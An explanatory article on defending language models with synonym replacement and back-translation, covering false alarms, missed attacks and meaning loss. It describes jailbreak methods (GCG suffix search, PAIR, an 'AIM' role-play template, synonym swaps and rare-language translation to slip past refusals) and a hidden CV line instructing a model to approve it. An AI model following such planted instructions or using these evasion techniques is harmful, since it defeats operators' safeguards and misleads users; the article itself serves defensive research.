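# Synonym replacement and back-translation in detecting attacks on language models: false alarms, missed attacks and loss of meaning

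## What are synonym replacement and back-translation, and why might they expose an attack?

Synonym replacement and back-translation are two automatic ways of rewording a text. Synonym replacement swaps some of the words for others with the same meaning. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back again. Researchers in language processing have long used both to make paraphrases and extra training examples. Since 2023, some have also used them to defend large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

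Synonym replacement and back-translation are used to defend against attack prompts, which are inputs written to make a model do what its developer or operator forbids. A system using either method rewords each incoming prompt and runs the model on the new version. Attacks are expected to stop working once their wording changes, while benign prompts, which contain no attack, are expected to get much the same answer as before. The system misses any attack that still works after rewording, and it harms ordinary users when rewording substantially changes the answer to a benign prompt.

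### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful material, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is an attack prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes three ways to make one. A person can write it by hand, often as a role-play that casts the model as a character without rules. A program can search for a string of text that makes the model give the forbidden answer. A second language model can also draft attempts, which a judge then scores.

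Two automated attack methods appear in many tests of defences. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix token by token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads text). As Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, the program identifies promising substitutes for each position, tries replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting suffixes are mostly gibberish. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, uses an attacking model to rewrite the request until the target complies, and its prompts read as fluent English.

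A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in material the model processes, that diverts the model from the user's task. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that line because nothing in its design separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's text. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and some papers call it hijacking.

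A failed jailbreak usually ends in a refusal, which a detector can look for, but after a failed prompt injection there is no refusal because the model does what the user asked.

### The two operations on one sentence

Take a harmless request: "Write a short letter to my landlord about the broken heating."

The standard recipe for synonym replacement is the one in *EDA* (2019), a paper on enlarging small training sets. The program picks *n* words at random, skipping stop words such as "a", "to" and "the", which carry little content. It replaces each chosen word with a random synonym and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. A common source of synonyms is WordNet, a database that links English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to sets of synonyms (Miller, *WordNet*, 1995). If *n* = 2 and the program picks "short" and "broken", the result might be "Write a brief letter to my landlord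 about the faulty heating." It could also begin "Write a curt letter", because "short" has that sense too and the recipe doesn't check which sense the writer meant.

Some systems have a language model choose the synonyms. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, prompt a model to replace the verbs and nouns with similar words, which lets it use the whole sentence as context.

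Back-translation needs a translation system and a second language, called the pivot. With French as the pivot, the system first produces "Écrivez une courte lettre à mon propriétaire au sujet du chauffage en panne." It then translates the French back into English without referring to the original. A good system might return "Write a short letter to my landlord about the heating failure." A worse one might write "to my owner", because *propriétaire* can mean either "landlord" or "owner". Back-translation can change word choice, word order and grammar at once, without anyone choosing the changes.

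*Lost In Translation* (2023) calls back-translation by its other common name, round-trip translation. Designs differ in which intermediate languages they use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, a detector for both kinds of attack, choose one at random. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, translate the prompt through three languages in a row, all from outside English's Indo-European family, before returning it to English.

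Both operations fall between character-level edits and full paraphrase in how much they change a prompt. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early defence of this type, inserts or overwrites characters at random, which would turn the example into something like "Write a sh%rt letter to my lanqlord". In full paraphrase, a language model rewrites the whole request, producing something such as "My heating has stopped working. Draft a few lines to let the landlord know." Zhang and colleagues class synonym replacement as a word-level change and back-translation as a sentence-level one.

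A benign prompt that Ji and colleagues ran through Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, shows the difference between the levels. The prompt asks for a detailed film review and says in a separate sentence that the answer must be in English and all lower case. The synonym version asks for a "comprehensive critique" and keeps the rule in its own sentence, while the paraphrase combines the request and the rule in one sentence.

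The methods range from editing small units of text to editing large ones, but changing a larger unit doesn't necessarily do more damage to the meaning. Ji and colleagues point out that changing only letters can garble a benign prompt until the model can no longer interpret it. A careful paraphrase may preserve the full meaning even though it changes nearly every word.

### Why a small change might break an attack

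These defences assume that attack prompts are more fragile than benign ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this fragility to attackers' reliance on crafted templates or on a long search through complicated changes, so even a minor alteration may undo the result. A request for a letter to a landlord can be worded in many ways, nearly all of which will produce a letter, but a string that a program found by trying thousands of candidates doesn't have a similar range of alternatives that work.

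*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea. An attacker starts with a request that the model refuses, then revises it repeatedly until the model accepts it. The number of rounds this takes suggests that successful jailbreaks are rare and scattered among failed attempts. A small change to a successful jailbreak will therefore probably produce a prompt that the model refuses, whereas a small change to a benign prompt leaves it benign.

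There is strong evidence that attack strings found by search are fragile. Robey and colleagues took GCG suffixes that worked on Vicuna and Llama 2 and randomly altered 10% of the characters. For some of the kinds of edit they tried, the attacks' success rate fell below 1%. To simplify their mathematics, they assumed that a suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when *k* or more of its characters differ from the original. A smaller *k* means that fewer changes are needed to stop the attack. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports a similar test on gibberish prompts found by an optimiser. Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the prompts that had worked, and changing two or more broke over 90%. This kind of search stops when it finds a string that works, and it doesn't favour strings that would still work after small changes.

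Lin and colleagues also tested the benign half of the assumption, but they disturbed embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model, instead of changing words. On models from the Llama, Vicuna and Qwen families, an exhaustive search always found some disturbance that turned a successful jailbreak into a refusal, and never found one that did so for a benign prompt. Two things limit how far this result supports synonym replacement. First, refusals and intact attacks alternated as the strength of the disturbance rose. A change picked at random may therefore leave an attack intact even when some other change would break it, which is a reason to try several. Second, the researchers checked only for refusals, and a benign prompt can escape refusal but still get a different answer.

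Templates are harder to expose because a role-play in fluent English works through what it describes, and rewording may leave that description intact. Zhang and colleagues expect back-translation to help because it rewrites the whole template, but *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes fluent attacks of this type as surviving both paraphrase and character edits.

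Yung and colleagues suggest that back-translation can make a hidden harmful aim easier to recognize, which is a reason to use it that does not depend on attacks being fragile. Attackers often hide the aim behind vague or roundabout phrasing, and translation systems tend to return more common words. In one of their examples, "driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving", and GPT-4, which had complied with the original prompt, refused the plainer one. This works only if the model would refuse the plain request.

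Rewording can also help an attack. NIST lists synonym swapping ("pilfer" for "steal") and translation into less common languages among the techniques that attackers use to get past refusals, so a defence that swaps words at random may soften a harmful request instead of exposing it. Ji and colleagues made seven reworded versions of a GCG prompt about breaking into a database. Vicuna-13B refused six of them but answered the synonym version, in which "stealing" had become "obtaining". That version also kept much of the gibberish suffix, so the softer verbs may not be the only cause, and one example can't show how often this happens.

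### Comparing variants or answering one

Each reworded copy of a prompt is a variant, and a defence can do two quite different things with it.

One method is to make several variants of the prompt and compare the model's answers. The system measures how much the answers disagree, a number called response divergence, and flags the prompt as an attack if this number passes a set threshold. JailGuard works this way. The method can also catch prompt injections, because answers can disagree even when none of them is a refusal. For example, some variants of a tampered CV may produce an approval and others a proper assessment. The variants are used only to test the prompt, so a mistake on a benign prompt, such as a request for a letter about the heating, is a false alarm that blocks the request.

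The other approach is replacement, in which the system discards the original prompt and has the model answer the variant, as Yung and colleagues do. The system doesn't flag prompts, so it can't raise a false alarm in the strict sense. Instead, the user gets a worse answer, perhaps a letter to the wrong person, and may never learn that the model was answering a different question. In Yung and colleagues' test, GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school maths problems in their original wording and 357 after translation through three languages.

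Robey et al. and Ji et al. combine elements of both. The model answers several variants of the prompt, the system takes a vote on whether those answers are refusals, and the user receives one answer from the winning side. A benign user can therefore be wrongly refused or get a poorer answer. All of these designs need extra computation, and NIST notes that rewriting prompts or pooling answers may also lower the quality of the model's output.

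### A word with two meanings

"Backtranslation" also names a defence that involves no translation between languages. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the target model first answers the original prompt. A language model then infers the prompt from that answer alone, and the target model receives the inferred prompt. If it refuses, the system refuses the original too; otherwise the user gets the first answer unchanged. The idea is that the inferred prompt is likely to state the harmful request plainly because the attacker did not write it.

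A better name for this method is prompt inference from the response. Its results are not evidence about translating a prompt into another language and back, so a reader who sees a figure for "backtranslation" needs to check which method produced it.

Two related usages can also cause confusion. In machine translation research, "back-translation" has an older meaning. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) describes translating genuine text from the target language into the source language to create paired training data. The "translate" operation of Ji and colleagues only goes one way, translating the prompt into French, which the model then answers in English.

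### Counting the mistakes

Three measures describe a detector. Recall is the share of attack prompts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. Suppose that 1,000 prompts arrive in a day and 20 of them are attacks:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
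| Benign prompts | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is 16 out of 65, or about 25%, so about three out of four people the system blocks have done nothing wrong.

Terms vary between papers. Lin and colleagues write "detection rate" for recall and "false-alarm rate" for the false positive rate. Like Zhang and colleagues, they include in their tests only those attack prompts that had already succeeded against a target model. This makes sense because a detector isn't needed for prompts the model refuses unaided.

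Where the model answers a variant, the corresponding measures are the attack success rate and benign utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that still get the forbidden result with the defence in place. Benign utility is how well the defended model answers benign prompts. Wang and colleagues instead report a "defense success rate", which is the share of attack prompts that fail.

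Precision needs the most care because it depends on how common attacks are. On a test set of 500 attack prompts and 500 benign ones, the same detector would flag 400 attacks and 25 benign prompts. Recall would still be 80% and the false positive rate 5%, but precision would rise from 25% to 94%.

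## How do the two operations change what a text says, and can the change be measured?

Synonym replacement changes a prompt's meaning mainly by picking a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "short" becomes "curt". Back-translation fails in more ways, since it can turn a name into an ordinary word, drop a negation or break an instruction.

Semantic fidelity is the degree to which a variant keeps the statements and requests in the original. Of the several ways to measure it, a similarity score computed from embeddings takes the fewest resources, but the score can be high even when the variant reverses the original's meaning.

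### Synonyms for the wrong sense

WordNet divides each word into senses and gives each sense its own set of synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) shows why this matters with a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only synonym WordNet lists for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and for that sense WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". A program that pools the two sets and picks at random has a one in three chance of choosing the word that fits, and otherwise produces a sentence like "I highly urge it".

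Chiang and Lee counted how often this happened in the output of PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), a 2019 program that attacks text classifiers. A text classifier sorts texts into categories, which in this case were world news, sports, business, and science and technology. PWWS swaps words for WordNet synonyms until the classifier chooses the wrong category. It swapped 26,600 words in 4,140 news items, or about six per item. Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of each original word, then sorted the swaps:

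| Kind of swap | Share of swapped words |
|---|---|
| Synonym for the sense used in the sentence | 20.2% |
| Synonym for a different sense | 75.4% |
| Another form of the same word, such as a noun for a verb | about 3.8% |

In one item, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and a scientist analysed a poisoned politician's "lineage" instead of his blood. In another, about a company researching peptides, "wins grant to study" became "profits yield to bailiwick", and "A company" became "amp company", presumably because "A" is also the abbreviation for ampere.

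These shares may not hold for a defence that replaces words at random. PWWS looks for swaps that push the classifier towards a mistake, and a word with the wrong meaning is more likely to do that than a true synonym. The software that identified the senses can also make mistakes, which would change the counts. But any program that pools synonyms from a word's different WordNet senses will sometimes choose one with the wrong meaning.

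JailGuard also takes its synonyms from WordNet. Zhang and colleagues print one sample, made from a jailbreak in which the model plays Niccolò Machiavelli, who has invented an amoral chatbot named AIM. The synonym variant changed "hypothetical story" to "supposititious fib". "Fib" is a synonym for "story" in the sense of a lie, but here the word meant a piece of fiction. "Supposititious" does mean "hypothetical", but few people would write it, so even a synonym for the right sense can make a prompt strange. The variant also changed "doesn't have" any moral guidelines to "doesn't get" any.

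### Other sources of synonyms

A program can also find candidate words without a dictionary. One method takes the words whose embeddings are closest to the original word's embedding. Others use a masked language model, which predicts a word from the words around it. Chiang and Lee tested one embedding method and two methods based on BERT, a masked language model. Both BERT methods take the model's top predictions for the word's position, but one hides the original word first and the other leaves it in place.

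They collected 30 candidates per word from each method and checked them against WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30:

| Method | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

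When the word was hidden, BERT produced about one synonym with the right sense for every twelve words tested. It was nearly as likely to produce an antonym. This makes sense because a word can fit a gap without meaning the same as the original. For example, both "delicious" and "awful" fit "The food was ___".

WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, so some of the "other words" may be usable. Chiang and Lee did not have people rate these words, but most of the examples they print are unrelated to the original word.

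A chat model that chooses the synonyms, as in Ji and colleagues' defence, may do better than all three methods. The studies of word substitution described here tested only older methods, so they give no error rate for chat models.

### How readers judge the swaps

People who compare original and altered texts often find that the meaning has changed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked readers to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for an acceptable change. Texts altered by TextFooler, an attack program that replaces words with others that have the nearest embeddings, averaged 3.28, and those altered by the earlier GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned "riveting" into "baffling"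 and a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

These ratings depend heavily on context. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate single swaps from 1 to 7. PWWS's swaps averaged 3.83 when raters saw only the two words, but 2.70 when they saw the words in a short piece of the text. TextFooler's average fell less, from 3.88 to 3.47. Hauser and colleagues conclude that WordNet's synonyms are often related to the original word, but in the wrong way for the sentence. This agrees with Chiang and Lee's count.

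The damage also accumulates. If each swap has probability *q* of preserving the meaning, and the swaps are independent, a text with *i* swaps has probability *qⁱ* of coming through intact. Hauser and colleagues averaged this over the numbers of swaps that each program made:

P(intact) ≈ Σ p(*i*) × *qⁱ*

Here p(*i*) is the share of altered texts with *i* swaps. They counted a swap as preserving the meaning if its average rating reached "somewhat agree", and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve it. The calculation treats the swaps in one text as independent, which they aren't really, but it is still a useful warning for defences too. Even if 90% of swaps preserved the meaning, only about 35% of variants with ten swaps would have no swap that changed it.

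Some studies report much better results, largely because they ask an easier question. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original and altered reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The results varied widely between programs:

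- For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from the originals.
- For PWWS it was 74.8%.
- For two programs that use masked models, BAE and CLARE, it was 55.4%, only slightly better than guessing.

In *Double Perturbation* (2021), readers gave the same positive or negative label before and after a synonym substitution for 85% of original texts and 71% of texts that the researchers had already altered to make a classifier easy to fool. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that readers' accuracy on altered film reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals.

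These results are compatible with the poor ratings for meaning. A long negative review usually expresses its opinion several times, so it can lose many details and still be clearly negative, whereas a prompt may state a requirement only once. If "short" becomes "curt" in a request for a letter to a landlord, nothing else in the request shows that the word should be "short".

### What back-translation loses

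Translation systems tend to return common words, which may expose a hidden harmful aim but can also remove details that matter. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes an experiment that uses this tendency to remove the characteristic style of model-written sentences. The researchers translated the sentences into Japanese and back with NLLB-200, an open translation system, and treated the content as unchanged. That's reasonable when an unusual word is only stylistic, but a name or a technical term may have no common equivalent.

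*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) gives several examples of texts that a smaller NLLB model translated into Chinese and back. The single word "tenaska", an energy company's name given without context, came back as "Fish". A list of course descriptions from "jones graduate school" became a list of courses "at SUS", and a film that was "no glance" became "not a one-shot". But a headline written as an ordinary sentence, about extending school hours to help low-income families, came back almost unchanged.

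Zhang and colleagues' sample has more serious errors. They back-translated the same Machiavelli prompt, with these results among others:

| Original | After back-translation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "amoral chatbot" | "pool chatbot" | An unrelated word replaced the adjective |
| "a character named AIM" | "a character named end" | The system translated a name as an ordinary word |
| "AIM is" | "intend to be" | The system read the name as a verb |
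| "it can't do something" | "you can do something" | The negation disappeared and the subject changed |
| "act as Niccolo Machiavelli" | "at niccolo machiavelli" | The instruction lost its verb |

The lost negation reverses the original rule that AIM must never tell Niccolò it can't do something. In the variant, AIM must never tell him that "you can do something".

The prompt also forbids apologies such as "I'm sorry" in the answer. After translation, that sentence has no main verb, so it no longer forbids anything. A benign prompt can contain similar rules, such as a word limit or a list of phrases to avoid, and the same kind of error would remove them. The translated sample was also entirely in lower case, which would matter in a prompt containing code or a question about capital letters.

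Because this prompt was a jailbreak, the damage probably helps the detector. With benign prompts, both operations produce false alarms, some of which Zhang and colleagues attribute to small shifts in meaning.

### How well current models preserve meaning

The best language models of 2026 make far fewer such errors. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate 100 difficult English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. While choosing the sentences, they tested for many kinds of error reported in earlier research and found that recent frontier models nearly always preserved numbers, dates, idioms and the force of words such as "can" and "must".

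The most consistent remaining problem was losing track of who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" would come back as "the concerns were dismissed". This happened when a passage mentioned two people of the same sex and the reader had to work out which one a pronoun meant. A benign prompt that asks a model to summarise a dispute between two colleagues could lose the information the user wants.

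Implied meaning was another weak point. Burkert and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says "I'm not saying he lied" and then points out that his figures don't match the documents. A translation can keep both statements but lose the implied accusation that he lied.

Results also depend heavily on the pivot language. Burkert and colleagues scored each returned sentence from 1 to 5, then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. On the hardest 50 sentences, the average over all the models was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Languages that make up a larger share of web text generally scored higher. A defence that picks its pivot at random, as JailGuard does, may therefore damage a prompt badly on one run and hardly at all on another.

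Newer models have reduced the gap. The earliest models in the test, from 2024, averaged around 0.33 on the languages with the least data, and the best recent ones reached about 0.74. Turning on a model's reasoning mode improved its translations in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05.

Sending a prompt through several languages gives errors more chances to enter. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated English passages through chains of four languages and back into English. A model judged the results, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A passage needed a score of at least 80 to pass, so it could pass despite an error that changed its meaning.

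Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, had a pass rate of 97.0% on passages translated through chains of languages with plentiful training data, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. Its pass rate fell to 59.2% on chains that included languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Amharic. The next-best model passed 32.0% of the time on those chains.

Informal writing had the lowest pass rate of any category, at 30.8% averaged over all models and chains, compared with 61.5% for passages testing basic meaning. In a separate set of deliberately difficult passages, pass rates averaged 35.3% for idioms and cultural metaphors and 39.2% for words with several meanings. People often use slang and idioms with chatbots, so benign prompts may pass less often than the carefully written sentences in many translation tests.

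These results don't apply to every system a defence might use. NLLB models are smaller and cheaper than frontier language models, and researchers were still using them for back-translation in 2025 and 2026. Older language models can also add text that wasn't in the original. In *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025), the researchers had to clean up translations that contained extra notes or mixed several languages. Llama 2 produced most of the mixed-language translations. An automated defence would need a similar check, or it would pass the extra text to the model as part of the user's prompt.

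A well-known objection to using round-trip tests to judge translation quality is that the second translation can happen to undo a mistake in the first, so a bad translation into the pivot language returns as good English. This makes no difference to a defence, because the target model receives only the returned English.

### Why a high similarity score can mislead

The usual automatic measure of semantic fidelity compares the embeddings of the original and the variant. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, *u* and *v*, and the program calculates their cosine similarity:

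cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ. Many programs accept a reworded text if its score passes a threshold.

A very simple encoder shows what can go wrong. Give every word its own position in the list, and enter 1 if the word appears in the text and 0 if it doesn't. Take the instruction "Please do not delete any files in the shared folder", which has ten different words, and compare it with two variants:

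| Variant | Same meaning? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Please do delete any files in the shared folder" | No, reversed | 9 / √(10 × 9) ≈ 0.95 |
| "Please keep every file in the shared folder" | Yes | 5 / √(10 × 8) ≈ 0.56 |

The variant that would destroy the files scores much higher than the faithful one because it shares more words with the original. A changed number causes the same problem, because a request to plan a dinner for 15 people differs by only one word from a request to plan it for 50.

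Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attack programs use as a filter, often fails to detect when replacing words changes a text's meaning. They replaced between one and ten words in each news item and measured the similarity to the original. Antonyms gave almost the same scores as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right sense. When they used random common words instead, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, even after ten replacements. Attack programs often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. Other sentence encoders behaved similarly. Chiang and Lee suggest using encoders designed to detect small differences, such as DiffCSE.

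Hauser and colleagues' ratings support the same conclusion. BAE accepts a swap only if the sentence similarity is at least 0.936, yet its swaps received the lowest average rating of the four programs in the study, 1.85 out of 7 in context. Higher similarity did go with better human ratings overall, so the score is somewhat informative, but a single threshold can't guarantee that a particular variant is faithful.

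Comparing individual words separates right-sense synonyms well from antonyms and random words, but poorly from wrong-sense synonyms. Chiang and Lee tested this using a score on which 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Word similarity scored at least 0.900 against random words and 0.980 against antonyms, the latter because the embeddings they used had been adjusted to push antonyms apart. It scored only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. These embeddings give a word the same numbers in every sentence, so "urge" is just as close to "recommend" in a film review as in travel advice.

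Grammar checkers don't reliably measure the change either. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per item.

Morris and colleagues made TextFooler's filters stricter by raising the thresholds to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences and adding a grammar check. Readers found that the new texts preserved meaning better, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Chiang and Lee found that many of the swaps that got through were ungrammatical changes of word form, such as a verb in the wrong tense. A defence with filters this strict might produce variants too similar to an attack prompt to disrupt it.

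### Entailment, judges and correct answers

Two-way entailment is a more direct test of meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A program trained to recognise entailment checks both directions, and the texts count as equivalent only if each entails the other. Checking both directions catches lost information. "The tenant wants a short letter about the heating" entails "The tenant wants a letter", but the second doesn't entail the first, because it leaves out the letter's length and subject. The test can also catch a reversal of meaning that cosine similarity misses, since a sentence and its negation contradict each other.

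Entailment applies to statements, but most prompts are instructions or questions, which are neither true nor false. A program first has to restate them as statements, such as "The user wants a letter under 100 words". Someone also has to decide how much loss to tolerate. If a variant drops one minor detail from a long prompt, it fails strict two-way entailment, even though the model's answer might be just as useful.

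People judging the texts can allow for such differences, but their answers can depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues point out that readers may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed, as when Shakespeare's "summer's day" becomes a "winter's day". They therefore asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues add that readers of long texts may miss a changed word, so they highlighted the changed words.

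People also disagree about fidelity. Burkert and colleagues had three professional linguists rate the fidelity of 300 back-translated texts from 1 to 5, and gave them a description of the meaning each text had to keep. Two linguists' ratings were still within one point of each other only 79% of the time.

Language models can do the same job at scale. Burkert and colleagues used three small models as judges, and the models' average scores correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' averages. Pairs of models came within one point of each other 92% of the time. The models were slightly stricter than the linguists, scoring 0.21 points lower on average. Burkert and colleagues instructed them to ignore changes of wording, style and formality if the meaning survived. That suits a test of translation, but a user who pastes in a formal letter and asks for advice on its tone would care about those changes.

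The most practical test is to check whether the task's correct answer stays the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues did this with positive and negative reviews. Arithmetic problems make the test stricter because changing one number usually changes the answer. This approach measures what matters to the user, and nobody has to define what counts as the same meaning. But a model can answer a damaged prompt correctly despite the damage, or fail on a faithful prompt because the new wording is awkward. Many prompts, such as a request for a letter, also have no single correct answer to check.

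Rewriting a text can also change the correct answer without changing the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a task where a model must decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. Burkert and colleagues left puns and deliberate ambiguity out of their test because back-translation can't preserve them. Even a perfect paraphrase would spoil any prompt that asks about its own wording, such as a request to correct the grammar of a sentence, explain a pun or count the words in a paragraph.

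## How well did the two operations protect text classifiers?

Rewording protected text classifiers well against many attacks that depended on particular words, but poorly against some that depended on sentence structure. It usually lowered accuracy on ordinary text by a few points. Researchers first tried both operations on classifiers, then built on that work to defend language models.

An attacker can alter a few words of a text so that the classifier gets it wrong, as PWWS and TextFooler do. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, for instance by adding a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", to some film reviews and labelling them all positive. A classifier trained on this data handles normal reviews correctly but calls almost any review containing "cf" positive.

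The defence against either threat rewords each text and classifies the new version. The usual measure of any harm to the classifier's performance is clean accuracy, the share of texts no attacker has altered that get the right label.

### A guarantee from random synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used synonym replacement in *SAFER* to build a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers an attacker who may replace every word in a text, as long as each new word comes from a fixed table of synonyms.

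The system makes many variants of the text, replacing each word at random with one from a list of similar words. It classifies all the variants and returns the most common label. For a classifier *f*, a text *X* and a random variant *Z*, the share of variants that fall in class *c* is

*g*(*X*, *c*) = P(*f*(*Z*) = *c*)

and the system chooses the class with the largest share. This technique is called randomised smoothing, and researchers had mainly used it on images.

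The guarantee depends on synonyms having many replacements in common. The defence draws these replacements from a longer list than the attacker's list of synonyms. If an attacker swaps "film" for "movie", the defence still picks from mostly the same words and so produces mostly the same variants.

For each word, let *q* be the smallest share of its replacement list that also appears in the list of any one of its synonyms. For the whole text, let

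*Q* = 1 − (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where the product covers the words the attacker can change. Ye and colleagues prove that no permitted set of swaps can move any class's share by more than *Q*. At worst, the leading class loses *Q* and the runner-up gains *Q*, so the label cannot change if

*g*(*X*, leader) − *g*(*X*, runner-up) > 2*Q*

Suppose a review has three words with synonyms, and *q* is 0.95 for each. Then *Q* is about 0.14, and the leading label must be more than 29 percentage points ahead, so a vote of 90% to 10% is enough but 60% to 40% is not. With ten such words the lead must exceed 80 points, and with fourteen even a unanimous vote is not enough.

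Trying every variant would take too long, so Ye and colleagues sampled 5,000 per text. They required a slightly larger lead to allow for sampling error, which kept the chance of wrongly certifying a text to at most 1%.

The length of the replacement list affects accuracy and the strength of the guarantee. The next table gives results for a small neural network on IMDB film reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews whose label is both correct and guaranteed.

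| Maximum words in each replacement list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Short synonym lists barely affect the classifier, but they overlap less, so the system can guarantee fewer labels. Very long lists overlap more but contain words that have little to do with the original, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

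BERT did better than the small network. Without a defence it labelled 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, and TextFooler cut this to 20.1%. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews. Clean accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy, so the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than four points. The guarantee was much weaker on Amazon product reviews, which had five labels. The small network's certified accuracy there was only 24.9%, though this was higher than the 14.0% of the best earlier method.

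Ye and colleagues also trained their classifiers on randomly reworded texts, which made the classifiers better at handling odd word choices, including synonyms that fit a different sense of the original word. The guarantee covers only swaps listed in the table, so it doesn't apply when an attacker misspells a word or inserts a sentence.

### Back-translation against altered texts

Back-translation offers no such guarantee, but it undid many attacks in practice. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen ran six attack programs, including TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, against a BERT classifier of film reviews. They translated the altered reviews into Spanish, German and French and back into English. On average, at least one of the three languages undid over 66% of the attacks. TextFooler's changes were the easiest to undo and BAE's the hardest.

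One review began "Exceptionally well acted". TextFooler changed this to "Exceptionally opportune acted", and BERT labelled the review negative. Back-translation produced "exceptionally timely performed", which BERT labelled positive. The translation removed the wording that had caused the mistake, although it didn't recover the word "well".

A defence using one language should undo fewer than 66% of attacks, because that figure counts an attack as undone if back-translation through any of the three languages worked. When Bhandari and Chen back-translated TextFooler's examples through a single language, about half still fooled the classifier. They give no accuracy figures for unaltered reviews after translation, so any loss of accuracy on those reviews has to be estimated from other experiments. Attackers can also build examples that survive back-translation.

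More recent systems use a language model for the rewording. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase, summarise and back-translate each text, then took a vote among the classifier's labels for the three versions. On short film reviews, the vote raised BERT's accuracy against TextFooler from 4.7% to 79.1%, and against PWWS from 12.3% to 82.0%. Accuracy on unattacked reviews rose slightly, from 91.7% to 92.1%, but on unattacked news items, classified by a related model called RoBERTa, it fell from 94.6% to 92.4%.

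These results are strong, but they don't isolate the effect of back-translation. The prompt for that step specifies no pivot language and requires only the final English text, so GPT-4o may have paraphrased the input without translating it.

### Back-translation against backdoors

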